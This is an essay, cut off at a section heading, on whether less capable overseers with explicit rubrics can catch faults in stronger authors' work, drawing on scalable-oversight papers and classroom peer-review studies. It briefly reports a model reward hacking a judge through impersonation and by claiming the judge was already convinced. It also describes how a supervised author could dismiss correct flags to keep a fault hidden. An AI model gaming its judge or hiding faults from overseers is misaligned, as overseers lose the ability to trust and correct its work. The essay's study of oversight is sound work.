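# Can Less Capable Overseers Improve Stronger Model Outputs When Given Explicit Criteria?

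## The question and why classroom evidence bears on it

Scalable oversight studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully do or check unaided. Researchers use the term for two problems, a shortage of supervisors' time and a shortage of their ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a definition for each: one from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, about making good use of limited human supervision, and one from Bowman and colleagues in 2022, about supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task needs. Adding reviewers would ease a shortage of time but would do much less about a shortage of ability. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses.

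In one family of proposals, the less capable party only criticises the work, often against a written list of criteria, and a more capable party writes it.

Suppose a first-year student receives an essay on why American banks failed in the early 1930s. The student could not have written it, but has a list of what it should do. It should state its claim in the opening paragraph, give figures that match their cited sources, and answer the strongest rival explanation. The student looks up a cited table, finds that the essay has attached the 1931 figure to 1930, and writes a note saying so. The student is the overseer, the person or model that criticises or judges the work. The essay's writer is the author, who produces and revises the work. The note is a critique, a written account of what is wrong, which may include advice on how to fix it. The list is a set of explicit criteria, or a rubric.

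A patient student can check some items on that list, such as whether a figure matches a table. But to judge whether the essay answers the strongest rival explanation, the student has to know the rival explanations. A student who doesn't know them may tick the box because one paragraph opens with "some historians disagree".

### Who is weak, and who decides

In the essay example, a weak critic advises a strong author, who does the writing and can ignore a wrong remark. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, favour this arrangement for language models, arguing that the critic only has to point the revision in a direction that does not mislead, which requires less than labelling or judging an answer.

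In the reverse arrangement, a strong critic advises a weak judge, and the judge gives the verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, in which small models judged the answers of larger ones.

People often use "critique" both for a weak critic advising a strong author and for a strong critic advising a weak judge, so a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about the other. A false objection from the weak critic does harm only if the strong author believes it, but one from the strong critic does harm if the weak judge cannot refute it, which is much more likely. Revision may also improve an essay without establishing that it is fit to accept, while a verdict sorts good essays from bad ones without improving them.

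### Saunders and colleagues' experiment

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave the historical statement of critique-based oversight for language models in the OpenAI paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They worry that if evaluators check carelessly, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but contain systematic flaws. They propose having the same model also write critiques for the human evaluator to read.

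Paid labellers looked for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Those shown eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those with no help. To check whether labellers were simply accepting whatever the model offered, the team also had writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Labellers with critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for those without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% for the unassisted, so the extra flaws were about as likely to be real as the rest.

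This is good evidence that critiques direct attention, but weaker evidence about overseers facing tasks beyond their ability. The labellers could do the summarising themselves in about ten minutes, and the critic was the same model that wrote the summaries. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy.

Two of their other results deserve more attention. First, models were better at recognizing a poor summary than at describing what was wrong with it, and this gap did not shrink as models grew. Second, larger models improved their own summaries after reading a critique, while small models gained little or nothing. But critiques beat a plain instruction to improve the answer only when the team picked the most helpful-looking critique out of several, and picking the best of eight rewrites made without a critique did about as well, possibly better. So it was unclear from the start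 how much of the improvement in a revised answer came from the critique.

### Why checking may be easier than producing

Saunders and colleagues base their argument on the idea that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. A clear example from computer science is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a long logical formula makes the whole formula true. Finding such a choice may require an enormous search. But as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out, an AI that has found one can include it with its answer, and the human then only has to substitute the values and check the result. Showing that a proposed choice fails is easier still, since one false clause is enough.

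A filled-in formula is easy to check because its values serve as a short certificate. An AI that reports that no values work generally has no certificate that short to offer, and a policy proposal or a literature review is more like that report than like the filled-in formula. Saunders and colleagues concede that evaluation is not always the easier task. They give the example of a question about solving climate change, where checking the answer raises hard economic questions that may require climate predictions to check.

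A model has a generation-verification gap when it is better at checking answers than producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give the example of a model that correctly confirms that Paris is the capital of France more often than it produces "Paris" when asked for the capital. They distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. A factual gap resembles the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. The logical formula is an example of a computational gap. An aesthetic gap is the ability to see that a passage is well written without being able to write one like it, and it is hard to measure objectively. When the researchers trained open models on invented facts, the models learned to verify each fact before they could produce it. But after the researchers changed a fact and retrained the models, the models produced the new answer while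 still confirming the old one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, supply a formal definition, for a generator f and a verifier g:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J is the average quality of a set of answers, û_g is the verifier's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight, in the simplest case 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". So f[w(û_g)] is the generator's answers after filtering. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the verifier keeps 50 of the answers, 40 of which are right. Quality rises from 60% to 80%, a gap of 20 points. A verifier that kept answers at random would have a gap of zero on average, and a bad one can have a negative gap. On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found gaps of zero or below for several small models under nearly every verification method, although those models could solve some of the problems.

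The definition measures selection among finished answers. It does not cover critiques that lead an author to write something new, so a gap of zero does not prove that the verifier would be useless as a critic. Still, the gap is the best-studied related quantity, and the case that matters for oversight is when f and g are different models. Song and colleagues found that the gap grows as the verifier gets stronger and shrinks as the generator gets stronger.

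*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the decline can be steep. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves in obvious ways, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so the solution looks sound even though the answer is wrong.

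*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests, more hopefully, that verifiers may not need to match the strongest generators, but it bases this on a comparison that sets a low bar. Mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in proofs by three leading models of that year, and each model judged its own steps correctly more often than it had written them correctly. A model that marked every step as correct would score exactly as well at judging as it had at writing. The comparison also tests each model on its own work, whereas an overseer weaker than the author needs an advantage at checking that is large enough to cover the difference in ability between them. When Pandit and colleagues tried weaker verifiers, these passed nearly every step, and almost all their mistakes were approvals of incorrect steps, which is the worst kind of mistake for an overseer to make.

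### Three assumptions

Plans for oversight by criticism need more than the general idea that checking is easy. They assume that:

1. Weaker evaluators can find faults in work that they could not produce.
2. Explicit criteria make up for missing expertise.
3. A stronger author can turn a fault report into better work.

Any of these may hold while the others fail. The student with the bank essay might notice the wrong figure without the list. The list might not help the same student judge the rival explanation, and might only lead them to tick that item with confidence. The author, told about the figure, might correct it but keep the paragraph of argument that depended on the old one. These cases can't be distinguished if an experiment reports only a better final score.

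### What students can stand in for

Schools and universities have used a version of this arrangement, peer assessment, for decades. Topping (1998) defines it as one in which people consider the worth or quality of the work of "peers of similar status". Feedback research, a neighbouring field, studies which comments writers act on and whether their writing gets better. The two fields offer non-expert human reviewers, written criteria in real use, and expert marks for comparison, which experiments on language models often lack. Some systems also test the reviewers first; Calibrated Peer Review, for example, has students score essays of known quality.

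The basic results are encouraging. Xiong and Schunn (2021), in *Reviewer, essay, and reviewing-process characteristics that predict errors in web-based peer review*, cite an average correlation of 0.63 between students' ratings and instructors'. That is respectable agreement across a class, but it still leaves many individual essays with the wrong mark. They also report that in several earlier studies, a reviewer's ability had no strong effect on how accurate or useful the review was. A meta-analysis of 24 studies, *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing*, found that students who took part in peer feedback improved their writing more than students who got no feedback, by 0.91 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.41 to 1.42. Their advantage over students who assessed their own work was 0.33, with an interval that nearly reaches zero.

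It is unclear how far this evidence carries over to AI. The ability gap between students is modest, partly by definition, since Topping excludes postgraduates who mark undergraduates' work. If ability hardly matters within one class, the class may just be too uniform to reveal its effect. Xiong and Schunn note that in a massive open online course, where students vary far more, the weakest fifth of reviewers were less accurate. In their own data, from ten high schools, reviewer ability helped to predict which ratings were too harsh but not which were too lenient, and weak models tend to err by being too lenient.

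Students can also read and understand the whole essay, whereas an overseer of AI work often has too much output to read. A rubric is of limited use to someone who has seen only a small fraction of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code, and they expect the volume of such output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

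Models are also trained against their reviewers, through thousands of rounds of adjustment towards whatever the reviewer rewards. A student may flatter the classmate reviewing their work, but does not go through this training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that one model began using impersonation and announcing that the judge was already convinced.

These three differences all make the classroom the easier setting. If criteria fail to help a student reviewer there, they are unlikely to help an overseer who is further behind the author in ability, sees less of the work and faces an author trained to please. A success in the classroom is much weaker evidence about such an overseer than a failure would be.

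The last difference is that many classroom studies measure what students can do afterwards rather than whether the reviewed essay improved, because teachers want students to learn. Students who take part in peer feedback also read other people's essays critically, and that alone may help them write better next time, even if the comments they received were no use. A language model with fixed weights doesn't get this benefit, because it carries nothing over from one review to the next. The most relevant evidence on whether a critique improves the work being reviewed therefore comes from studies that compare a first draft with its own revision.

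## Choosing the overseer's job: finding faults or advising on repairs

A critique can detect faults, which means correctly identifying problems in the work, and it can offer repair advice, which is guidance that would improve the work if the author followed it. The student reading the bank essay detects a fault by writing that the cited table gives this figure for 1931, not 1930. To advise on the essay's thin treatment of rival explanations, the student might suggest a comparison with Canada, where banks had branches across the country and did not fail. The student can find the wrong year by checking the table carefully, but needs to know banking history to suggest the comparison.

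Psychologists who study writing have long treated finding faults and fixing them as separate steps. *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision* (Patchan and Schunn, 2016) builds on a 1980s model in which a writer detects a problem, diagnoses it, and then chooses a strategy for fixing it. Skilled writers do better at every step, partly because they know more kinds of problem and more fixes for each. But someone could be good enough at detecting problems and still be very bad at fixing them. It makes sense to ask such an overseer only to find faults and to leave the repairs to the more capable author.

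### How Wu and Schunn tested the two skills

In *Assessor writing performance on peer feedback*, Wu and Schunn measured both skills in the same reviewers. They studied 234 students, mostly aged 17, in an advanced writing course at three American secondary schools. Each student read a one-page passage about the separation between people and nature and wrote an essay on its author's rhetorical strategies. Each then reviewed four classmates' essays, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other.

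All the reviewers used the same rubric, an expert scoring guide adapted into language students could follow. Six of its eight dimensions covered matters such as thesis, evidence and organisation, and the other two covered language. Each dimension had a prompt for a comment and a seven-point scale with descriptions. An essay earned a 7 for its thesis if the introduction connected the passage's strategies to its argument, and a 3 if the thesis was too general or only restated the question. Before the study, teachers went through an example essay and some comments on it with the students, and the class discussed which comments would help. The students then practised on another essay and compared their ratings.

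Trained coders split the reviews into 7,964 comments. They set aside praise, summaries and remarks about language, sorted the remaining 4,022 comments into 27 topics, and kept the seven most common, such as an unclear thesis, too little evidence and weak explanation of the evidence. They then recorded which of the seven problems each essay actually had. Because the reviewers had all written essays on the same task, the coders could also tell which reviewers had avoided a given problem in their own work. Writing instructors judged whether each comment would improve the essay if its author followed it.

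| Reviewer's own essay | Odds of flagging a real problem | Odds that a comment was helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Free of the specific problem | × 1.14 (not significant) | × 2.41 |
| One point higher on the rubric dimension | × 1.04 (not significant) | × 1.25 |

Students who had a problem in their own essays flagged it in other people's about as often as students who didn't. On three of the seven topics, students with the problem flagged it more often, but they may also have raised those topics more often where there was nothing wrong. The kind of problem mattered far more than the reviewer. Compared with problems of evidence, the odds of flagging a problem were nearly twice as high for explanation and less than a third as high for organisation.

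For advice, however, students whose own essays were free of the problem had more than twice the odds of saying something helpful about it. Based on the standard errors, the true odds ratio is between about 1.5 and 3.8 for advice and between about 0.9 and 1.4 for detection. These students may therefore have a small advantage in detection, but it is unlikely to be as large as their advantage in advice.

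Wu and Schunn write that strength on a topic made helpful feedback more than twice as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. In the simpler version of their model, the probability that a comment was helpful rose only from about 86% when the reviewer's own essay had the problem to about 94% when it did not. The bar for "helpful" was also low, since a comment telling the author to expand on his or her ideas could pass as a small improvement. Only about 2% of comments gave advice that would have made the essay worse, so the weaker students' advice was more often useless than harmful.

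Wu and Schunn also found that comments explaining the problem had 1.65 times the odds of being helpful, and comments with a general suggestion had 1.76 times the odds. Comments with a specific solution had about half the odds. Only a tenth of the comments offered one, and they did not expect this result and cannot fully explain it. Earlier, Nelson and Schunn had found that authors were more likely to act on comments that offered solutions. If both findings hold, authors are more likely to act on specific fixes from novices, even though those fixes are less likely to help them.

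### Whether the rubric deserves the credit

Wu and Schunn conclude that the supports in the reviewing process appear to be enough for weaker writers to detect problems accurately. This would be excellent news for oversight, since it would mean that a written list can substitute for ability. But the study can't establish that, because every student had the rubric, and the weaker students might have done just as well without it.

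Other features of the study could explain the same result. Every student had the training as well as the rubric. Every student had also read the one-page passage and just written an essay about it, so they all knew the subject about as well as the classmates they were reviewing. People also find it easier to see errors in someone else's writing than in their own, because they tend to correct their own errors in their heads as they read. So a student could leave a problem in their own essay and still notice it in a classmate's without a rubric.

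The instructions may also have masked differences in ability. Reviewers had to write at least one comment on each dimension, and many of the topics came in pairs, such as too little explanation and poor explanation. A reviewer who wrote only one comment on explanation could raise only one of those problems. A strong student who saw both and mentioned one would score a hit and a miss, the same as a weak student who saw only one. Detection was also low overall. The model's baseline implies that a reviewer flagged about a third of the problems present, so the two groups were equally accurate but both missed most of the problems.

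Some experimental evidence suggests that instructions change what novices look for. Patchan and Schunn (2015), in *Understanding the benefits of providing peer feedback*, cite a study by Wallace and Hayes in which eight minutes of instruction led students to make more changes to a text as a whole, whereas novices usually change individual words. This supports the idea that criteria direct attention. It does not show that criteria close the gap between weak and strong reviewers, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In a study by Chong that Wu and Schunn discuss, students with better language skills identified grammatical errors more accurately.

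To test whether a rubric makes up for ability, an experimenter would give it to a random half of the weak reviewers and a random half of the strong ones, then see whether it helped the weak ones more. If it helped both groups equally, it would be useful but would not narrow the gap between them. Research of this kind is scarce. Mu and Schunn (2025) report little work in higher education even on the easier question of how the usual features of comment prompts affect the helpfulness of comments.

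### Faults that the whole class misses

The choice of topics is a more serious limitation. Wu and Schunn picked the seven problems that students commented on most, which was reasonable because they needed enough comments to analyse. But they therefore tested detection only on faults that students already tended to notice, and would have missed a fault that appeared in every essay if no student mentioned it.

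The topics they left out include misunderstanding the passage's argument, misunderstanding a rhetorical strategy, and citing inaccurate evidence. To catch these, a reviewer has to know what the passage says and what the technical terms mean. A reader who knows much less can spot most of the seven common topics, such as weak transitions or too few quotations. An overseer of expert work needs to catch the errors of substance, and the study provides no evidence on whether weak reviewers can.

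Gao, Schunn and Yu (2019), in *The alignment of written peer feedback with draft problems*, give a reason for pessimism. They compared students' comments with the problems in the drafts and found that most comments dealt with the less challenging problems. Students rarely mentioned the specific problems that most writers had.

This isn't surprising, since the reviewers had also written the essays. Suppose nobody in a class knows that a claim about causes needs a comparison group. Most of the essays will lack one, and almost no reviewer will object. A researcher who compared the class's strong and weak students on this fault would find that ability made no difference, because none of them could see it. Strong and weak students can therefore detect a fault equally often even when an expert would detect it far more often. Adding reviewers from the same class would not help much either, which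 limits the value of combining several overseers.

For AI oversight, a shared blind spot of this kind is worse than a random miss, because a model that makes an error due to a gap in its training may be reviewed by a model trained on much the same material. Wu and Schunn advise teachers to focus their own comments on problems that are widespread in the class, since students are unlikely to raise them. The equivalent for AI would be to reserve scarce expert time for the faults that weak overseers never report, but someone must first identify those faults.

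### Strong authors with weak reviewers

If weak reviewers can point out faults but give poor advice on fixing them, a strong author should be able to work out the repairs. Two studies of university students tested roughly this idea.

Patchan, Hawk and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of skill diversity on commenting and revisions*, studied the 38 students in the top and bottom quarters of a cognitive science course at a selective university, ranked by verbal score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Strong writers acted on an average of 1.2 criticisms per review whether the reviewer was strong or weak. Patchan and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the weak reviewers' comments were as good as the strong reviewers', reasoning that capable writers would have ignored bad ones. This evidence is weak, because the comparison included only about 16 strong writers. They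 also could not measure whether the final papers improved, because most students had reviewers of mixed ability.

In their 2016 study, Patchan and Schunn fixed this problem by randomly assigning 189 authors in a large psychology course to receive reviews only from strong students or only from weak ones. The authors had written three-page papers on whether a news site had reported a psychological study accurately. Writing experts then checked which comments each author had acted on and whether each change improved the paper. The figures below cover substantial criticisms (those about argument, clarity or content, not wording) of strong authors' papers.

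| Strong authors only | Weak reviewers | Strong reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms received per author | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| Share that the author acted on | 29% | 33% |
| Share of those changes that improved the paper | 22% | 29% |

Weak reviewers seem to have been of some use to strong authors, perhaps about half as much as strong reviewers. Strong authors made about 0.7 successful changes with weak reviewers and about 1.3 with strong ones, because all three rows favour the strong reviewers and the effects multiply. Neither the difference in uptake nor the difference in the quality of the changes was statistically significant, and Patchan and Schunn conclude that strong authors benefit equally from both kinds of reviewer. That is a fair conclusion for each row separately. Chance may also account for part of the combined difference, since the study tested each step separately, but it would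 still be rash to tell a strong author that the reviewer's ability makes no difference.

The two studies had conflicting results for weak authors. In the 2012 study, these authors acted on twice as many criticisms from strong reviewers as from weak ones, 2.2 per review against 1.1. In the 2016 study, they acted on a smaller share of the strong reviewers' criticisms, 27% against 38%, and made better changes in response to the weak reviewers. Part of the difference arises because the first figures are counts and the second are shares. Strong reviewers write more criticisms, so authors can act on a smaller share of them and still make nearly as many changes. Patchan and Schunn suggest that strong students may have written comments that were too advanced for weak authors to use. An overseer of advanced AI is less capable than the author it reviews, so the results for strong authors matter more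 here.

In the 2016 study, Patchan and Schunn split the class into strong and weak students using a composite of test scores and course grades. The two groups differed by 2.8 standard deviations on that composite, but their drafts differed by only 0.63 standard deviations, averaging 17.0 and 14.8 points out of 40. With a difference of that size, a draft from the weak group would score higher than one from the strong group about one time in three. In the 2012 study, the gap in final drafts was 1.3 standard deviations, which would reduce this to about one time in five.

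The labels are also relative to each university. The strong students of 2016 had an average verbal score of 599, which would have put them in the weak group of 2012. A weak reviewer in these studies was often someone who could have written a decent version of the paper, so we can learn little from these studies about an overseer who could not have written any version of it.

Zong and Schunn (2023), in *Does matching peers at finer-grained levels of prior performance enhance gains*, divided students more finely, into four levels. They followed 766 biology students across four or five assignments and recommend matching reviewers with authors of the same level. In their simulation, matching raised performance by about 0.15 standard deviations for the lower two levels and 0.25 for the upper two, compared with random pairing. This seems discouraging for oversight, which can't match the overseer's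 ability to the author's.

However, they measured the student's score on the next assignment, not the quality of the revised draft. Most of the benefit came from writing reviews, and receiving comments rarely helped. For the top quarter of authors, the amount of feedback they received from reviewers at any level had no significant effect on their next assignment. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer an equal over a weaker critic for improving a particular piece of work.

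All these classroom studies share an author, Schunn, who declares an interest as co-inventor of the review software that several of them used. Replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

### The same overseer, a better author

So far the question has been whether weak reviewers detect faults as well as strong ones. Anyone planning oversight also has to consider what happens when the author improves and the overseer stays the same.

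Measuring a fault-finder takes two numbers: the hit rate, which is the share of real faults the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases the overseer flags. Both are needed because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Suppose an overseer has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and reviews 100 outputs from each of two authors.

| | Weaker author | Stronger author |
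|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 60 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 40 | 90 |
| Faulty outputs flagged (70%) | 42 | 7 |
| Sound outputs flagged (30%) | 12 | 27 |
| Total flags | 54 | 34 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 21% |

The overseer is exactly as skilled in both columns. With the weaker author, 42 of 54 flags are right. With the stronger author only 7 of 34 are, because there are fewer faults to find and many more sound outputs to be wrong about. In general, if a share p of the outputs is faulty, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

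share of flags that are right = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

For 78% of its flags on the stronger author's work to be correct, this overseer would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 30% to about 2%. Catching more faults would barely help, because even if it caught every one, only 10 of its 37 flags would be correct.

Reviewers can seem more accurate than they are when most of the work they review has faults. In Wu and Schunn's study, students made 2,153 comments on the seven common problems, and 1,921 of them (89%) fell on essays that had the problem. But most of the essays had most of the problems. By a rough calculation from the study's averages, comments scattered at random over the same topics would have been right nearly three times in four. The same averages imply that the students flagged about a third of the problems that were present and raised false alarms in about 11% of the cases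 where a problem was absent. At those rates, if they reviewed an author who left a given problem in only one essay in ten, about a quarter of their flags for that problem would be right.

This arithmetic assumes that both rates stay the same as the author improves, which is probably too optimistic. Zhou and colleagues' verifier caught only 17% of the stronger model's wrong solutions, a far smaller share than it caught of the weaker model's. If the hit rate in the example fell to 17% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 30%, fewer than 2 of about 29 flags would be right, and a flagged output would be less likely to be faulty than an unflagged one. This is a pessimistic case, since a verifier that misses so many faults may well raise fewer false alarms too, but only measuring both rates can rule it out.

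Weak reviewers may also fail to adjust to the quality of what they read. Patchan and Schunn (2015) analysed 186 reviewers from the same psychology course, who had each reviewed four papers, all by strong writers or all by weak ones. They counted the comments that described a problem without offering a solution. Strong reviewers wrote 10.2 of these about the weaker papers and 7.3 about the better ones. Weak reviewers wrote no fewer about the better papers (7.3) than about the weaker ones (6.9).

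The extra criticisms may have been accurate, since even the better papers averaged only 2.4 on a five-point scale. Nobody checked the comments against the papers' actual faults. Patchan and Schunn think the pattern reflects students' beliefs about what a review should contain, not an inability to tell good papers from bad. Either cause would have much the same effect in an overseer, because someone who believes that a proper review names seven problems will name seven even if the paper has only one.

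False alarms are harmless only if the author, however strong, is good at sorting the flags. Jin and colleagues' case for weak critics depends on something like this skill, since they ask only that the critic not mislead the revision. The students in the 2016 study sorted poorly. They ignored about two-thirds of the substantial criticisms, and only about a quarter of the changes they did make improved the paper. Patchan and Schunn suspect that they picked the comments that were easiest to act on. A language model may sort better, or it may do whatever the critic asks, in which case the stronger author in the example would alter 27 sound outputs to repair 7.

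Sorting also lets the author under supervision decide which flags to act on. When 27 of 34 flags are wrong, the author is usually right to dismiss a flag. But an author that wanted to keep a fault could dismiss the correct flag on it too, and that dismissal would look like all the others. The overseer could not easily object after being wrong so often. The arrangement therefore works best when both sides want the fault fixed, and it gives much less protection against an author that does not.

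The classroom evidence favours asking a weak overseer to identify and explain faults, perhaps with a general suggestion, over asking for specific repairs. The overseer must also be allowed to answer "I found nothing wrong". Requiring every reviewer to comment on every dimension does no great harm when most essays are poor, but it produces false alarms when the author is strong. Each flag should also include evidence that makes it quick to check. The author may need only a minute to check a student's comment that the table gives the figure for 1931, but an afternoon to check a comment that the argument feels thin. If twenty-seven comments each took an afternoon to check, the time spent could easily outweigh the benefit of finding the seven real faults.

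## Writing criteria that a less capable overseer can apply

An overseer who must back each flag with evidence needs criteria that lead to evidence. The student with the bank essay can use "Every figure matches its cited source" to know where to look and what would count as a fault. If the criterion is "The argument is convincing", the student can only report an impression, which good prose alone can create.

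### The main choices

In holistic grading, an assessor reads the whole work and gives it one grade. In itemised grading, usually called analytic grading, the assessor judges each criterion separately and then combines the results. According to a guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), itemised rubrics are often more accurate for individual students, while holistic rubrics are easier and cheaper to use for large populations. An itemised rubric also records which criteria the work failed, so the author knows what to revise.

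The criteria can be general or specific to the task. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer medical questions, using another model's judgements as the reward. A fixed list of four general items, such as whether the response was free of factual errors, worked less well than a separate list for each question. The item about factual errors doesn't help a weak overseer, who still has to work out whether the medical answer contains any.

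*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested how the choice of criteria affects judging. Models of several sizes compared good and bad answers to health questions, using no criteria, five general ones, a set of 37 that many questions shared, or criteria specific to the question. The specific criteria worked best. The judges tended to mark the coarser criteria as met for good and bad answers alike, which produced many ties. But the test favoured specific criteria, because the researchers made the bad answers by telling a model to satisfy the criteria for other questions, and such answers are easy to catch with criteria for the right question.

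Items can be yes/no or graded. HEQCO reports that three to five levels are most common for graded items. A level such as "mostly clear" means little to someone who hasn't seen the usual range of work, and a weak overseer often hasn't. A yes/no item avoids this problem but gives the same result for an essay with one wrong figure as for an essay with twenty. Asking the overseer to list every figure that doesn't match its source shows the difference without requiring more expertise.

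Examples can also show what a level means. In *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds*, raters scored students' writing by comparing it with example texts. Their scores agreed with holistic and itemised ratings and varied less between raters. The same examples worked for several tasks, at least within the same genre, but an overseer may have no examples for a new kind of work.

### Adding up the ticks

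Most itemised rubrics end in a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues write it, in effect, as:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the work meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. They gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. Suppose the rubric for the bank essay has two essential items, three important ones and two optional ones, for a total weight of 4.7. An essay that fails one essential item because its figures are wrong, but meets every other criterion, scores 3.7/4.7, or 79%. An essay with accurate figures that misses only two important items scores lower, at 3.3/4.7, or 70%.

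*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) sets out three assumptions behind adding up scores on separate criteria. The first is that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on any other. The second is that equal steps on a graded scale are worth the same, so that going from 2 to 4 counts as much as going from 8 to 10. The third is that criteria do not interact, but a sweeping claim and thin evidence may each be tolerable alone and unacceptable together. Six criteria make 15 pairs that could interact in this way.

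The sum also works only if the overseer can apply every item. Suppose the student can't judge whether an essay answers the strongest rival explanation, and always ticks that item. The item then adds the same amount to every essay's score, so the ranking depends only on the other items. Giving the item a higher weight doesn't help, because that only brings the scores closer together. A rubric that gives most of its weight to substance can therefore still rank essays by their formatting if the overseer can't judge the substance.

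The exact weights seem to matter less than expected. When Gunjal and colleagues dropped the labels marking some items as more important, the trained model scored 38.8% on their medical benchmark, against 37.2% with the labels. Sadler notes that in research on formulas that imitate expert judgement, equal or even random weights have sometimes done nearly as well as carefully fitted ones.

Minor items should not be able to outweigh a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models trained on a weighted sum of criteria learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Requiring the work to pass every essential item would prevent this, but it also makes an overseer's mistakes more likely to sink sound work. If an overseer wrongly fails sound work on each item 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, sound work will pass all of five essential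 items only 59% of the time. The list of essential items should therefore be short and contain only items that the overseer can check well.

### What research on teachers' rubrics found

Education researchers judge a rubric by its reliability (whether raters who use it agree with each other) and its validity (whether their scores track the quality they are meant to measure). The evidence on reliability is fairly encouraging. *A review of rubric use in higher education* concludes that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) cites work, including a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, that found marking more reliable with a rubric.

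But raters can agree because they are all responding to the same irrelevant feature. To test for this, Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two essays on economic globalisation: a polished one that did not properly address the question, and one that answered every part of it but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Business students and education students, most of the latter fairly new teachers, each marked one essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one.

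| Average mark | Polished, off-target essay | Correct essay with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Education students, no rubric | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Education students, rubric | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Business students, no rubric | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Business students, rubric | 58.4 | 59.2 |

The rubric lowered both essays' average marks in both groups, but it lowered the correct essay's mark more. The polished essay's lead grew from 6.8 points to 9.5 among the education students, and the correct essay's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8 among the business students. Writing mechanics counted for only 10 of the 100 points, yet the correct essay lost about 41 in both groups. The raters may have let its spelling affect their marks for understanding and argument.

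One pair of essays is too little evidence to settle the question, and the gaps changed so little that chance may explain part of the change. Raters may also have marked more harshly the second time because they had already marked the same essay. Still, the experiment gives no sign that a rubric makes untrained raters look past an essay's surface features. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that rubrics may not improve marking unless raters are well trained in using them.

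Recent meta-analyses mostly test whether students learn more when they receive the rubric, which is a different question. *Effects of rubrics on academic performance, self-regulated learning, and self-efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the factors it tested did not significantly change the effect, so its results offer little guidance on rubric design. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) found that in the most successful interventions, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised.

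### Sadler's objection

Sadler mainly argues that no list of preset criteria can fully capture quality. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have gone on. Any usable rubric therefore includes only some of the possible criteria, and it will leave out features that are important in some works. Some criteria can't be listed at all, because experts can recognise them but can't put them into words.

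Sadler proposes that a list of criteria is complete only if every outstanding work excels on all of them and no mediocre work does. Experienced markers often see exceptions of both kinds, and many respond by adjusting the scores on individual criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves.

This may be a little dishonest, but it protects the student from a bad rubric. The expert notices that the rubric has failed because the total clashes with their own sense of the work's quality. A weak overseer has a poor sense of quality or none, so they can't protect the student in the same way. Gaps in a rubric are therefore more dangerous when theVERY people who most need a rubric are using it.

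Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics and does not establish how often the mismatches occur. Sadler also admits that in holistic grading, markers' standards drift over a long session and a run of excellent essays makes the next one look worse. Holistic grading also depends on expertise that the overseer lacks.

Panadero and Jonsson (2020) reply to the critics more generally in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*. As Chartered College's *Revitalising rubrics* summarises their view, high stakes, rather than rubrics, cause distortions such as teaching to the test, and standardisation is less of a problem when teachers use rubrics to help students improve. This suggests a reasonable answer to Sadler, which is that a rubric listing only eight of fifty relevant criteria is still useful because it directs attention to places where faults may be found.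 The missing criteria do far more harm when people treat a high score as proof that the work is good.

### How CrowdCrit structured novices' critiques

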